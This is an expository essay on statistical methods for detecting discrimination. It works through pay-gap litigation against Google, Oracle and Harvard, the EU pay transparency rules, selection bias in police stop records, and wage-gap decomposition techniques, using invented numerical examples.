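The published figures fit at least two explanations. Managers may have favoured women when they handed out discretionary money. Or Google may have placed some women a level too low, and managers then rewarded them for outperforming men at the same level, as happened with the bonus at the two-grade firm. In that case, raising the men's pay removed a small advantage that had partly made up for the women's low placement. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what men and women at Level 4 had done before Google hired them, how good their work was, and how long they had waited for promotion. Google published none of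 this with the result. In 2022 it agreed to pay $118 million to settle the women's lawsuit, and to have an outside expert review how it assigned levels to new employees.

### OFCCP v. Oracle

Leaving the employer's categories out of an analysis can also be a mistake. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which polices discrimination by government contractors, sued the software company Oracle in January 2017. The U.S. Department of Labor (2017) said that Oracle paid white men more than women, African Americans and Asians with the same job title. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the regression supporting the complaint controlled for job title and "global career level".

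By the trial in December 2019, the agency was also alleging that Oracle discriminated when assigning people to jobs. If that was true, job title was itself a product of discrimination. The agency's expert, Janice Madden, presented an analysis that compared employees within broad functions such as product development.

Judge Richard Clark rejected Madden's analysis and recommended dismissing the whole case. According to the employers' group ASE, he found that the jobs required particular skills and often involved work on particular products, which affected pay, and that Madden did not compare people who did similar work. He also found that her measures of education and experience were "very rough estimates" that missed much of what Oracle paid for. Clark thought she had assumed away the most important question, which was what else could explain the raw disparities.

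The claim about job assignments did not persuade him either. He wrote that Madden did not try to study steering in the model, which left out the main factor influencing which job a person held. He also could not see how Oracle's executives could have caused systematic discrimination in pay when lower-level managers made most of the decisions. The HR Policy Association (2020) quotes his summary that "this is a case about discrimination, not simply a disparity".

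The final ruling in *Oracle* and the ruling on Farber's method in *Moussouris* addressed different questions. In *Moussouris*, Robart had to decide only whether the method was sound enough to consider. Clark made a similar decision before the *Oracle* trial when he refused both sides' requests to exclude expert evidence, as the docket in the U.S. Department of Labor's *FOIA Frequently Requested Records* shows. He then heard the evidence and found that it didn't prove the agency's case. The Labor Department decided not to appeal. Its *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020) noted that Clark had relied heavily on the credibility of witnesses and on a lack of supporting qualitative evidence.

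Clark's criticism is strong wherever a job category describes the work. An engineer who builds databases may earn more than one who maintains internal tools because other companies will pay more for database skills. An analysis that ignores this will report a disparity even if the employer treats everyone alike. But employers also decide who works on the better-paid product. Controlling for product answers Clark's objection about pay but doesn't resolve the complaint about job assignments.

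### Harvard's personal rating

The same dispute arose over university admissions, where two economists disagreed about a single variable. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging among other things that the university discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers scored each applicant on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. The personal rating was meant to reflect traits like kindness, courage and leadership, which the officers judged from essays, recommendations and interview reports. On average, Asian American applicants had better academic ratings than white applicants but worse personal ratings.

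SFFA's expert, Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. He argued that race influenced the rating, because Asian Americans received lower ratings than white applicants with otherwise similar files. Controlling for the rating would then hide one of the ways Harvard discriminated.

Harvard's expert, David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, kept the personal rating in his model. He argued that admissions officers weighed personal qualities and that the rating was the best available record of them. If Asian American and white applicants differed in what their essays and recommendations contained, he argued, that difference would look like discrimination in a model without the rating. Both economists, however, left out Harvard's overall rating because officers could take race into account directly when they assigned it.

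When Card's analysis controlled for the personal rating, being Asian American rather than white lowered an applicant's chance of admission by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. Without that control, the reduction was about a third of a percentage point and statistically significant.

Arcidiacono found a penalty against Asian American applicants whether or not he controlled for the personal rating. In *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), he, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty, and that controlling for the personal rating removed less than half of it. The personal rating was an important reason his figures differed from Card's, but they also differed because Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni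 and staff, and applicants on a special list kept by the dean, while Card included them.

Card and Arcidiacono's disagreement comes down to whether Harvard's officers marked Asian Americans down or the low ratings reflected a real difference in the files, and the ratings alone don't show which. If officers did mark them down, Card's model would probably understate even the part of the penalty that did not run through the rating, just as controlling for grade can hide unequal pay within grades. If the files really differed, Arcidiacono's preferred model would overstate the penalty.

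In 2019, Judge Allison Burroughs considered the estimates with and without the personal rating, preferred to include it, and found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. She observed that teachers and school counsellors seemed to have written less favourably about the personal qualities of Asian American applicants than about those of similar applicants, which could explain some of the difference in ratings. If so, part of any bias came from the high schools, but the rating would still not be a fair measure of applicants' character, and Harvard chose to rely on those letters.

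An appeals court upheld her decision in 2020. In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, but it didn't rule on which model was right. Chief Justice John Roberts cited a finding that Harvard's consideration of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. That figure concerned Harvard's use of race as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the personal rating.

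### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

In the American cases, the two sides argue about categories after someone has sued. The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, is meant to settle in advance who counts as comparable. It requires equal pay for men and women who do the same work or *work of equal value*. Employers have to judge value by objective, gender-neutral criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and should not undervalue relevant soft skills. Two people with different titles can therefore be comparable, and a shared title doesn't prove that two jobs have the same value.

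The employer still groups workers into categories according to those criteria, in cooperation with their representatives where national law or practice provides for this. Larger employers must then report the pay gap within each category, the overall gap, and the share of women and men in each quarter of the pay scale. If women's and men's average pay within a category differs by 5% or more, and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives.

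Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law. Poland brought in some of them, mainly about what employers must tell job applicants, in December 2025. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aimed for January 2027. Under the directive, employers with at least 150 workers must first report by June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 by June 2031.

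Much will depend on the categories. Suppose the two-grade firm with the $5,000 bonus treats each grade as a category. Men and women in grade 2 earn the same, and women in grade 1 earn about 3% more than men in that grade, so neither category reaches the 5% threshold. The report would still show women earning about 9% less overall and men holding 500 of the 800 best-paid jobs, but neither figure would oblige the firm to do anything more.

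If the 200 women whom the managers failed to promote do work of the same value as the people in grade 2, the directive would put both groups in one category, where men would average $85,000 and women $73,000, a gap of 14%. That gap would require an assessment unless the firm could justify it or correct it in time. But if the managers also kept the more demanding work from these women, their jobs would be worth less by the directive's criteria, and the firm could leave them in a separate category with the low performers.

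## What can be learned when the system decides who appears in the records?

An auditor who distrusts job grade as a control can leave it out and compare everyone at the firm, because the payroll file includes employees of every grade. Auditors of the police often can't make the equivalent comparison. Officers usually report force only against people they have stopped, so the records omit everyone they saw and let pass. If race affects whom officers stop, then being stopped is a mediator between race and force, as grade is between sex and pay, and the records contain only one value of that mediator.

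Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how this affects estimates of discrimination. One of their examples contrasts assault with jaywalking. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 100 are committing an assault, 100 are jaywalking, and 800 are doing nothing unusual. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but they stop jaywalkers only if they are Black. They use force on half the people they stop for assault and a tenth of those they stop for jaywalking, regardless of race.

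| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100, with force in 50 | 100, with force in 50 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 100, with force in 10 | none |
| Force per recorded stop | 30% | 50% |
| Force per person seen | 6% | 5% |

Officers used force against ten Black people only because of their race, since officers would not have stopped white jaywalkers. Yet anyone who had only the stop records would conclude that officers used force against white people at a rate 20 percentage points higher than against Black people.

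### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues study *encounters*, meaning every occasion when an officer sees a civilian. They ask what the officer would have done if someone of another race had been at the same place and time, behaving the same way. Their question leaves out earlier discrimination, such as a decision to send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods.

They then sort encounters by whether the officer would stop a minority civilian and whether the officer would stop a white one. Frangakis and Rubin developed this method, called *principal stratification*, for problems like the one with the drug that saves weak patients.

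| | Officer would stop a white civilian | Officer would let a white civilian pass |
|---|---|---|
| Officer would stop a minority civilian | Always-stop encounter, such as an assault | Discriminatory stop of a minority civilian, such as for jaywalking |
| Officer would let a minority civilian pass | Discriminatory stop of a white civilian | Never-stop encounter |

Recorded stops of minority civilians come from the top row and recorded stops of white civilians come from the left-hand column, so the two sets are different mixtures of stops. The records can't show which kind a particular stop was, because the officer faced only one person.

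To make progress, Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

- *Mandatory reporting*: officers use force only on people they stop, and the records include those stops.
- *Mediator monotonicity*: officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- *Relative non-severity*: for civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in discriminatory stops.
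- *Treatment ignorability*: once the auditor accounts for recorded circumstances, such as place and time, officers meet minority and white civilians in equivalent situations.

Treatment ignorability is a strong assumption, and Knox and colleagues do not insist that it is true, but they argue that selection causes problems even when it is. Monotonicity could also fail, for example if officers stop white people who look out of place in a Black neighbourhood because they suspect them of buying drugs. Knox and colleagues repeated their analysis without drug stops and got similar results.

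### The correction and the bounds

Let F be the share of recorded minority stops in which officers used force, and W the same share for white stops. The usual "naive" estimate of discrimination is F − W. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that are discriminatory.

Now imagine that everyone in the minority stops had been white. Officers would have let a share ρ of them pass, and so would have used no force on them. The remaining 1 − ρ would still have been stopped, and would have experienced force at the white rate, W. The effect of race among stopped minority civilians is therefore

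F − (1 − ρ)W = **(F − W) + ρW**

In the jaywalking example, F is 0.3, W is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, which matches the ten people out of 200. The naive estimate is too low by ρW. Adding control variables cannot fix this, because the white people officers let pass are still missing from the file.

Averaging the effect over all recorded stops, including those of white people, is harder because the auditor must know A, the rate at which officers would use force on minority civilians in always-stop encounters. The records give only the mixture F = (1 − ρ)A + ρR, where R is the rate in discriminatory stops. Relative non-severity means that A is at least as large as R, so A cannot be below F. A also cannot exceed 1 or F/(1 − ρ), its value if officers never used force in discriminatory stops. These limits on A give *bounds*, the narrowest range for the average effect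 that the data and assumptions allow. In the jaywalking example, A must be between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average effect between −3.3 and +6.7 percentage points. The true effect is +3.3. The range includes zero, so it does not show whether officers discriminate, but it excludes the naive answer of −20.

All of this requires a value for ρ. The stop records contain almost no information about it, so Knox and colleagues had to get a value from other sources.

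### The New York stops

They applied the method to about five million pedestrian stops that New York City police recorded between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. To set ρ, they used an earlier study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with the previous year's arrests in each racial group. They calculated that its results implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians and 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Another study, based on how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, implied at least 34% for Black civilians.

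| Black and Hispanic civilians | Naive estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffings due to race | about 10,000 | about 56,000 |
| Times officers laid hands on someone due to race | about 75,000 | about 307,000 |
| Share of all 779,894 uses of force due to race | 10% | 39% |

Under the assumptions, the naive figures are too low for any ρ above zero. The size of the error depends on ρ, and the 32% is itself an unexplained disparity in stops. Knox and colleagues consider it conservative because past arrests may also reflect discrimination. But it could be too high if officers were responding to differences in behaviour that arrest figures don't capture. I trust the direction of the correction more than the figure of 56,000.

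The published figures have also needed two corrections. An *Erratum* (2020) changed a sentence about how often officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall, from eleven times the naive estimate to nine times. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported a coding error in a table of effects per 1,000 stops. They had meant to set ρ to 0.32 for Black civilians but used 0.35. The error was small. For handcuffing, the table's lower bound was 16.6 extra cases per 1,000 stops, and a ρ of 0.32 gives about 15.5, the figure already in the article's text. *Corrigendum* changes only the table's estimates for Black civilians, not the 56,000 or the 39%. Even if the error had affected the 39%, fixing it would lower that figure by less than three points, because the correction is proportional to ρ.

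### When someone else makes the next decision

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) defend the ordinary comparison for a different kind of case. A police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to press charges. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. In a study of the prosecutor's decision, arrest is therefore a pre-treatment variable.

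Let Y(b) be the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives an arrested person as Black, and Y(w) the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same person as white. The target is the *second-stage effect*, which is the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among people the police arrested. An experimenter could measure it by changing only the stated race in each file.

Without an experiment, the auditor needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded case details, the prosecutor's perception of race must be unrelated to Y(b) and Y(w), the charging decisions that would follow if the prosecutor perceived the person as Black or as white. In practice, the records must include nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor's decision. The auditor also needs *overlap*, meaning that each kind of case could involve either a Black or a white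 suspect. If both conditions hold, the auditor can correctly estimate discrimination in charging by comparing charging rates within each kind of case and averaging the differences, even if the arrests were discriminatory.

Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated arrests in which officers discriminated both in whom they arrested and in what they wrote in their reports. The analysis recovered the prosecutor's true bias at every level of police discrimination they tried when it included the officer's report, but underestimated that bias when it left the report out. A slanted report does not distort the estimate because the second-stage effect attributes the slant to the officer. For the same reason, the estimate cannot reveal the slant.

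They then studied felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019, using 25,918 arrests in the analysis by race. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black suspects and 50% of white suspects. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offence and other case details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black suspects than for white suspects, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The data left out some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence. An omitted factor as informative as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of the estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offence could have.

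A small second-stage effect can coexist with a large disparity. In the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people accused of drug possession at nearly identical rates, yet 62% of those they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. The charging decisions preserved a disparity that was already present in the prosecutors' files, whatever its cause.

### Must two biases cancel?

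Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" condition. Suppose race were as good as random in police encounters and officers made no discriminatory stops of white people. Stops of white people would all be for things like assault, while stops of minorities would also include jaywalking. For the two groups to be comparable, officers would have to be exactly as likely to use force on jaywalkers as on assault suspects. If the groups also differed in unrecorded ways before the stop, the bias from those differences would have to cancel the selection bias exactly. Hardly any combination of real-world rates would meet these requirements.

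The argument is strong for an officer who both makes the stop and uses the force, because the officer's suspicion affects both decisions and no form records all of it. It is much weaker for the prosecutor. If the prosecutor sees only the file, and the auditor has the whole file, then unrecorded events on the street can affect the charging decision only through something the auditor has already held fixed, so the estimate can be unbiased without a coincidence. Knox and colleagues accept this principle, writing that the estimate is unbiased if the unrecorded factor has no effect on the later decision. They also regret that their earlier description of some assumptions as necessary may have caused confusion.

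Gaebler and colleagues also narrowed their claims. According to the reply, their original paper held that the formal results were the same whether there was one decider or two. In the later version, they still allow for some cases with one decider, such as when a driver's licence changes an officer's first impression of the driver's race, but they concede that discrimination in the use of force is hard to measure. Stop records alone are therefore not enough to measure discrimination in the use of force, which was the original subject of the dispute.

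### Which way the bias runs

Knox's group had concluded that the naive estimate understates discrimination. Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist whose work Knox and colleagues recommend in their reply, built an example in which it does the opposite. Half the officers are diligent and make many stops but seldom use force. The other half are lazy and make few stops, but are very violent towards the minority civilians they do stop. With 1,000 encounters in each row, the example works out as follows:

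| Officers | Civilians | Stops | Uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | Minority | 600 | 120 |
| Diligent | White | 500 | 50 |
| Lazy | Minority | 200 | 180 |
| Lazy | White | 100 | 10 |

Officers used force in 300 of 800 minority stops and 60 of 600 white stops, so the naive estimate is 0.375 − 0.1, or about 0.28. It is larger than each of three quantities an auditor might want:

- The effect of race on force among recorded stops, supposing that every stop would have happened anyway, is 0.25. Race adds 0.1 to the chance of force in the diligent officers' 1,100 stops and 0.8 in the lazy officers' 300, which makes 350 uses of force in 1,400 stops.
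- The effect among recorded stops, allowing for stops that would not have happened to a white person, is 0.26. This adds 20 more uses of force to the 350.
- The effect across all encounters is 0.12, because officers used force in 300 of 2,000 minority encounters and 60 of 2,000 white ones.

The example violates only the assumption of relative non-severity. If officers never stop a white person they would have let pass as a minority civilian, then 600 of the minority stops are always-stop encounters and 200 are discriminatory. Officers used force in 32% of the always-stop encounters and 55% of the discriminatory stops. The rates differ because lazy officers, who are the more violent group, stop minority civilians twice as often as white civilians, while diligent officers stop them only 1.2 times as often. Lazy officers therefore account for a larger share of the minority stops. Small changes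 to the numbers don't alter the result. Relative non-severity had determined the direction of the bias, and it seems doubtful wherever the officers who discriminate most in stops are also the most violent.

It undermines only some of the New York figures. The estimate that 39% of uses of force were discriminatory comes from the formula for stopped minority civilians, (F − W) + ρW, which does not use relative non-severity. In Humphreys's example, this formula gives 0.275 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is correct and still above the naive estimate. The lower bounds per 1,000 stops do depend on relative non-severity.

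### Counting the people the police let pass

Knowing how many minority and white civilians the police had seen would remove much of this difficulty. In the jaywalking example, dividing uses of force by people seen gives 6% for minority civilians and 5% for white civilians, and the difference is the effect of race across all encounters. Knox and colleagues propose collecting such data on highways, where speed cameras photograph every passing car. Researchers could link number plates to police records to find out which drivers the police stopped, searched or used force on. The cameras would also capture most of what an officer could see before deciding to stop a car.

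Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, found a way to manage with less. They estimate a *causal risk ratio*, the chance of force in an encounter if the civilian belongs to a minority, divided by the chance if the civilian is white:

causal risk ratio = (F / W) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does)

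The part in the second pair of brackets is the "bias factor". In the jaywalking example, F/W is 0.6, which makes officers look gentler with Black people. But the odds that a stop involves a Black person are 2 to 1, and the odds for an encounter are even, so the bias factor is 2. Multiplying 0.6 by 2 gives a causal risk ratio of 1.2, which matches 6% divided by 5%. The auditor needs only the racial mix of encounters, not their number, and can drop the assumptions of monotonicity and relative non-severity, but still has to assume mandatory reporting and treatment ignorability.

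For the New York stops, Zhao and colleagues obtained a naive ratio of 1.29 for Black compared with white civilians. The adjusted ratio was 13.6 when they took the racial mix from a population survey of the New York area, and 32.3 when they took it from a national survey about contact with the police. These two estimates differ only in the survey used. Neither survey counts the people whom officers see, and the estimates do not adjust for neighbourhood or behaviour. The adjusted ratios are large mostly because Black people make up a much larger share of the stop records than of the surveys, and that gap may have causes other than officers' decisions in an encounter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effect, but think it highly implausible that overestimation explains all of it.

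They also warn against using the effect among stopped people to infer the effect across all encounters. The two effects can have opposite signs even when officers, on average, discriminate against the same group in both stops and force. This can happen if encounters that run against the general pattern are unusually common in the records.

### Different questions about the same records

In the jaywalking example, every method could work perfectly and the answers would still differ:

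| Question | Answer | What the auditor needs besides stop records |
|---|---|---|
| Do officers treat people differently once they have stopped them? | No, the effect is 0 | Everything relevant that influenced the use of force, and comparable people of both races |
| How much more force did stopped Black people experience because of their race? | 5 points | The share of stops that were discriminatory |
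| How much does race raise the chance of force when an officer sees someone? | 1 point, or a ratio of 1.2 | The number of encounters for each race, or the racial mix for the ratio alone |

Gaebler and colleagues are mainly concerned with questions like the one in the top row, and Knox and colleagues with those in the other two. A police department that wanted to retrain officers in the use of force would need the answer in the top row. In this example that answer is zero, so the department would learn that retraining would not help, because all the discrimination is in the stops. The same zero would badly mislead a court that wanted to know how much force Black residents had suffered because of their race.

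The auditor also has to decide where the process begins, as in the clinic with the nurses and the physician. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even an analysis of everyone an officer sees is conditional on earlier decisions, such as where the officer patrols.

Hiring software creates the same problem when it rejects applicants before a recruiter sees them. If it applies a stricter standard to women than to men, the women who reach the recruiter will tend to be better candidates, so the recruiter could undervalue them and still make offers to men and women at equal rates. By the two-decider argument, an auditor who has everything the recruiter saw can still test the recruiter's decisions, but that test would not examine the software, even if it cleared the recruiter.

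Employers have an advantage over the police because they can keep every application. An auditor with the full log can compare offers across all applicants, which covers both screening and hiring. If the employer or its software vendor deletes the rejected applications, the auditor has to guess who was turned away.

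## What do decomposition methods call explained?

An auditor who has records of everyone, as many employers do, can estimate how much of a pay gap each variable accounts for. Economists and demographers do this with a *decomposition*, which splits the raw disparity into an "explained" part and an "unexplained" part. In these methods, "explained" has a much narrower meaning than "justified".

### The two standard formulas

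The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published one formula in 1955, for comparing rates such as death rates between two populations. Sort men and women into categories, such as university departments. Let p be the share of a group that falls in a category, and r the group's rate of success there. Then

gap in rates = Σ (p_men − p_women) × (r_men + r_women)/2 + Σ (r_men − r_women) × (p_men + p_women)/2

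where Σ means adding up over the categories. The first sum measures how differently the two groups are spread across the categories, and the second how differently they fare within them.

Across the six largest Berkeley departments combined, men's admission rate was about 14.2 percentage points higher than women's, calculated from the departmental figures. The explained part of this gap is 17.7 points and the unexplained part is −3.5, so department explains more than the whole gap. These figures would be the same if a central office had assigned the women to the crowded departments instead of the women choosing where to apply.

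In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, working separately, published a version that uses regression and can handle pay. The analyst fits pay = α + βX for men and again for women, where X is a characteristic such as experience. Because each regression line passes through its group's averages,

gap in average pay = β_men × (X̄_men − X̄_women) + [α_men − α_women + X̄_women × (β_men − β_women)]

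where X̄ is a group's average. The first term is the explained part, which values the difference in characteristics at men's rates of pay. The bracket is the unexplained part, or what women with their own characteristics lose by earning women's rates instead of men's. The analyst can also use women's rates as the reference, or an average of the two.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's formula is a special case of the regression version, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics. They also note that Oaxaca (1973) interpreted the difference in coefficients as the effect of discrimination. On that reading, discrimination covers what an employer pays for a given characteristic but not how the employer decides who gets it.

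### The two-grade firm

The firm that promoted all 500 of its high-performing men but only 300 of its 500 high-performing women shows what this leaves out. Half the men and 30% of the women are in grade 2, and the raw disparity is $6,000.

| | Men's pay rates as reference | Women's pay rates as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay in grade 2 | $85,000 − $50,000 = $35,000 | $85,000 − $51,429 = $33,571 |
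| Explained part | 0.2 × $35,000 = $7,000 | 0.2 × $33,571 = $6,714 |
| Unexplained part, grade 2 | 0.3 × $0 = $0 | 0.5 × $0 = $0 |
| Unexplained part, grade 1 | 0.7 × (−$1,429) = −$1,000 | 0.5 × (−$1,429) = −$714 |
| Sum | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The 0.2 is the difference between the two groups' shares in grade 2. If the firm used men's rates as the reference, it could report that grade explains 117% of the gap.

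The managers' bias is counted in the explained part because it changed how many women were in each grade, and the formula takes those numbers as given. If the managers had promoted only 100 women, the explained part would have risen to $14,000. Only unequal pay within a grade can enter the unexplained part. Firm A, which marked women down, and Firm B, which did not, have identical records, so their decompositions are identical too. At both firms, the part explained by grade is $6,000, which is more than the total gap of $5,000.

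The managers' bias cost women at the firm an average of $6,000 each, somewhat less than either $7,000 or $6,714. The decomposition overstates this cost because people in grade 2 are also better performers, so the apparent value of a promotion includes some of the performance bonus.

The 2023 version of *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* quotes Kitagawa's 1955 warning that a difference between two rates is not like the variance in a regression, more and more of which is "explained" as the analyst adds variables. As an example, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in a country's racial composition may account for little of the change in its poverty rate. At the two-grade firm, performance strongly affects an individual's pay but explains none of the pay gap between men and women, because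 they perform equally well.

### Several controls at once

Analysts often add controls one at a time and see how much the gap shrinks, as Farber did in the Microsoft case. Adding job title shrank the gap a lot there, but it might have had a larger or smaller effect if Farber had added it first.

Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, removes this dependence on order. The method starts from the formula for omitted-variable bias, which gives the change in a regression coefficient when the analyst adds controls. Let b₀ be the pay gap with no controls and b₁ the gap with all of them. Then

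b₀ − b₁ = Σ γ × (X̄_men − X̄_women)

where the sum runs over the controls, and γ is a control's coefficient in the regression that includes them all. Each term is one control's contribution, whatever the order.

At the two-grade firm, adding grade first and performance second attributes about $6,870 of the gap to grade and −$870 to performance. Adding performance first attributes $6,000 to grade and nothing to performance. In the regression that includes both, a promotion is worth $30,000 and high performance is worth $5,000. Gelbach's method multiplies these amounts by the differences between men and women, 0.2 for grade and zero for performance, so it attributes $6,000 to grade and nothing to performance.

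That is the right amount, but the method still attributes it to grade and doesn't show how men came to hold more of the senior jobs. It also can't detect a tainted rating. Suppose the firm pays no bonus, and the managers also give low ratings to the 200 women they fail to promote. Rating and grade would then coincide, so no regression could divide the $6,000 between them, and either one alone would "explain" all of it.

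### When sex affects the controls

Martin Huber argued in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015) that conventional decompositions amount to assuming a very simple causal model. Sex affects characteristics such as occupation, and both sex and those characteristics affect pay. People want to read the explained part as the effect of sex that passes through the characteristics, and the unexplained part as the effect that bypasses them. Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, state what this reading of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition requires:

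- No common cause links sex to the characteristics or to pay.
- Among people of the same sex, no common cause links the characteristics to pay.
- For each sex, pay is a linear function of the characteristics.

The second condition is the hardest to believe. It would mean that education and occupation were as good as random among women and, separately, among men. At the two-grade firm, it fails because performance affects both grade and pay.

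Huber's remedy is to control for circumstances at birth that might affect both a person's later characteristics and their pay. But auditors usually worry more about common causes that arise later, such as how well people work.

Huber and Solovyeva applied five methods to American wages from 2000 and found that the explained and unexplained parts of the gender gap often differed considerably between methods. Controlling for circumstances at birth made little difference, perhaps because they had data on few of them. When they included people's work histories as well as their current jobs, the explained part grew. An auditor should be wary of such an increase, because if an employer has promoted women slowly for years, their job histories will reflect that, and adding those histories will explain more of the gap.

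Making men and women more comparable can have the same drawback. The economist Conny Wunsch and colleagues found that the unexplained pay gap fell by up to 39% when they enforced comparability between the sexes and used a more flexible wage equation. Dropping people who have no counterpart of the other sex avoids guesswork, but it can also remove the people managers held back, as it does at the two-grade firm.

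### What would close the gap?

Newer methods estimate how a hypothetical change would affect the gap, instead of how much of the gap grade explains. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, ask how far a disparity would shrink if the disadvantaged group had the same distribution of some target variable as the advantaged group. At the two-grade firm, the target is grade. If each woman received a grade drawn at random from the men's grades, half the women would be in grade 2, and their average pay would rise from $61,500 to $67,500, which would close the gap.

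To use the method, the auditor must estimate the effect of the target, but not the effect of sex or race itself. The auditor must therefore have recorded everything important that affects both the target and the outcome. An auditor who ignored performance would predict that women's pay would rise by $6,714, the same figure as the explained part at women's rates. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings of the explained part "highly questionable" when such common causes are ignored.

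Their own example concerns the wages of Black and white men in a long-running American survey. The gap in average log wages was 0.41, which means that Black men earned about a third less. The target was the men's scores on an aptitude test from their youth. Childhood circumstances, such as family income, affect both scores and wages, so Jackson and VanderWeele controlled for them without assuming that they became equal. Let D₀ be the raw gap, D₁ the gap after controlling for childhood circumstances, and D₂ the gap after controlling for test scores as well. In a linear model, equalizing test scores alone would leave a gap of

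D₂ + r × (D₀ − D₁)

where r is the share of the effect of childhood circumstances that does not run through test scores. The second term is there because Black men's families would still be poorer, and this would still affect wages in other ways. D₁ was 0.30 and D₂ was 0.11, and the gap that would remain came to 0.14, a reduction of 66%. The standard error was 0.10, so the remaining gap could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate. Equalizing years of education instead would have reduced the gap by only 27%.

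*Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) estimates that about 71% of the gender pay gap in western Germany would disappear if women had the same job characteristics and work experience as men of the same age and education. Employers help decide who gets which job, so that 71% isn't necessarily fair. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals* applies this approach to the multi-step peer review process at the US National Institutes of Health. It models hypothetical interventions on the variables that lie between an applicant's race and the choice of proposals for panel discussion.

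The sociologist Ian Lundberg's *gap-closing estimand* is the gap that would remain if both groups received the target variable on the same terms. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2023) describes a version in which everyone receives a random draw from the whole population's distribution. At the two-grade firm, where 40% of employees are in grade 2, this would put 40% of men and 40% of women in that grade. Both groups would average $64,500, and the gap would again be zero. The number of senior jobs would stay at 800, whereas giving women the men's distribution would require 1,000. Like Jackson and VanderWeele's method, this one assumes that the auditor has recorded the common causes of grade and pay. It also assumes that what one person earns in a grade does not depend on who else is in it, which is doubtful if the firm has to create 200 senior jobs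 to give women the men's distribution.

### Who gets promoted, as well as how many

Yu and Elwert object that these interventions do two things at once, because they equalize how many people in each group receive a "treatment", such as promotion, and also hand it out at random. Their own decomposition separates the two. Let D be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for others, and let τ be what the treatment adds to a person's outcome. The gap between men and women is then the sum of four components:

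- *Baseline*: the gap if nobody received the treatment.
- *Prevalence*: women's average τ × (share of men treated − share of women treated).
- *Effect*: share of men treated × (men's average τ − women's average τ).
- *Selection*: the covariance of D and τ among men, minus the same covariance among women.

The new component, selection, is positive if the treatment goes to those who would gain most from it more reliably among men than among women. At the two-grade firm, a promotion adds $30,000 to anyone's pay, so the prevalence component accounts for the whole $6,000 gap and the other components are zero.

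For a case where selection matters, suppose another firm pays everyone in grade 1 $50,000. In grade 2 it pays high performers $80,000 and low performers $60,000. Half of its 1,000 men and half of its 1,000 women are high performers. Managers promote the 500 high-performing men to grade 2, but choose 500 women at random. Men average $65,000 and women $60,000. An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition by grade would leave the whole $5,000 gap unexplained, since equal numbers of men and women are in grade 2. An auditor might then suspect the payroll office, which pays equal performers in the same grade equally. Yu and Elwert's method would attribute the $5,000 to selection, so the auditor would look at the promotions instead.

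The same firm illustrates their objection to the earlier approach. If the managers promoted the 500 best performers of each sex, there would be no gap. Giving women random draws from the men's grades would create a $5,000 gap, because women would then be promoted regardless of performance.

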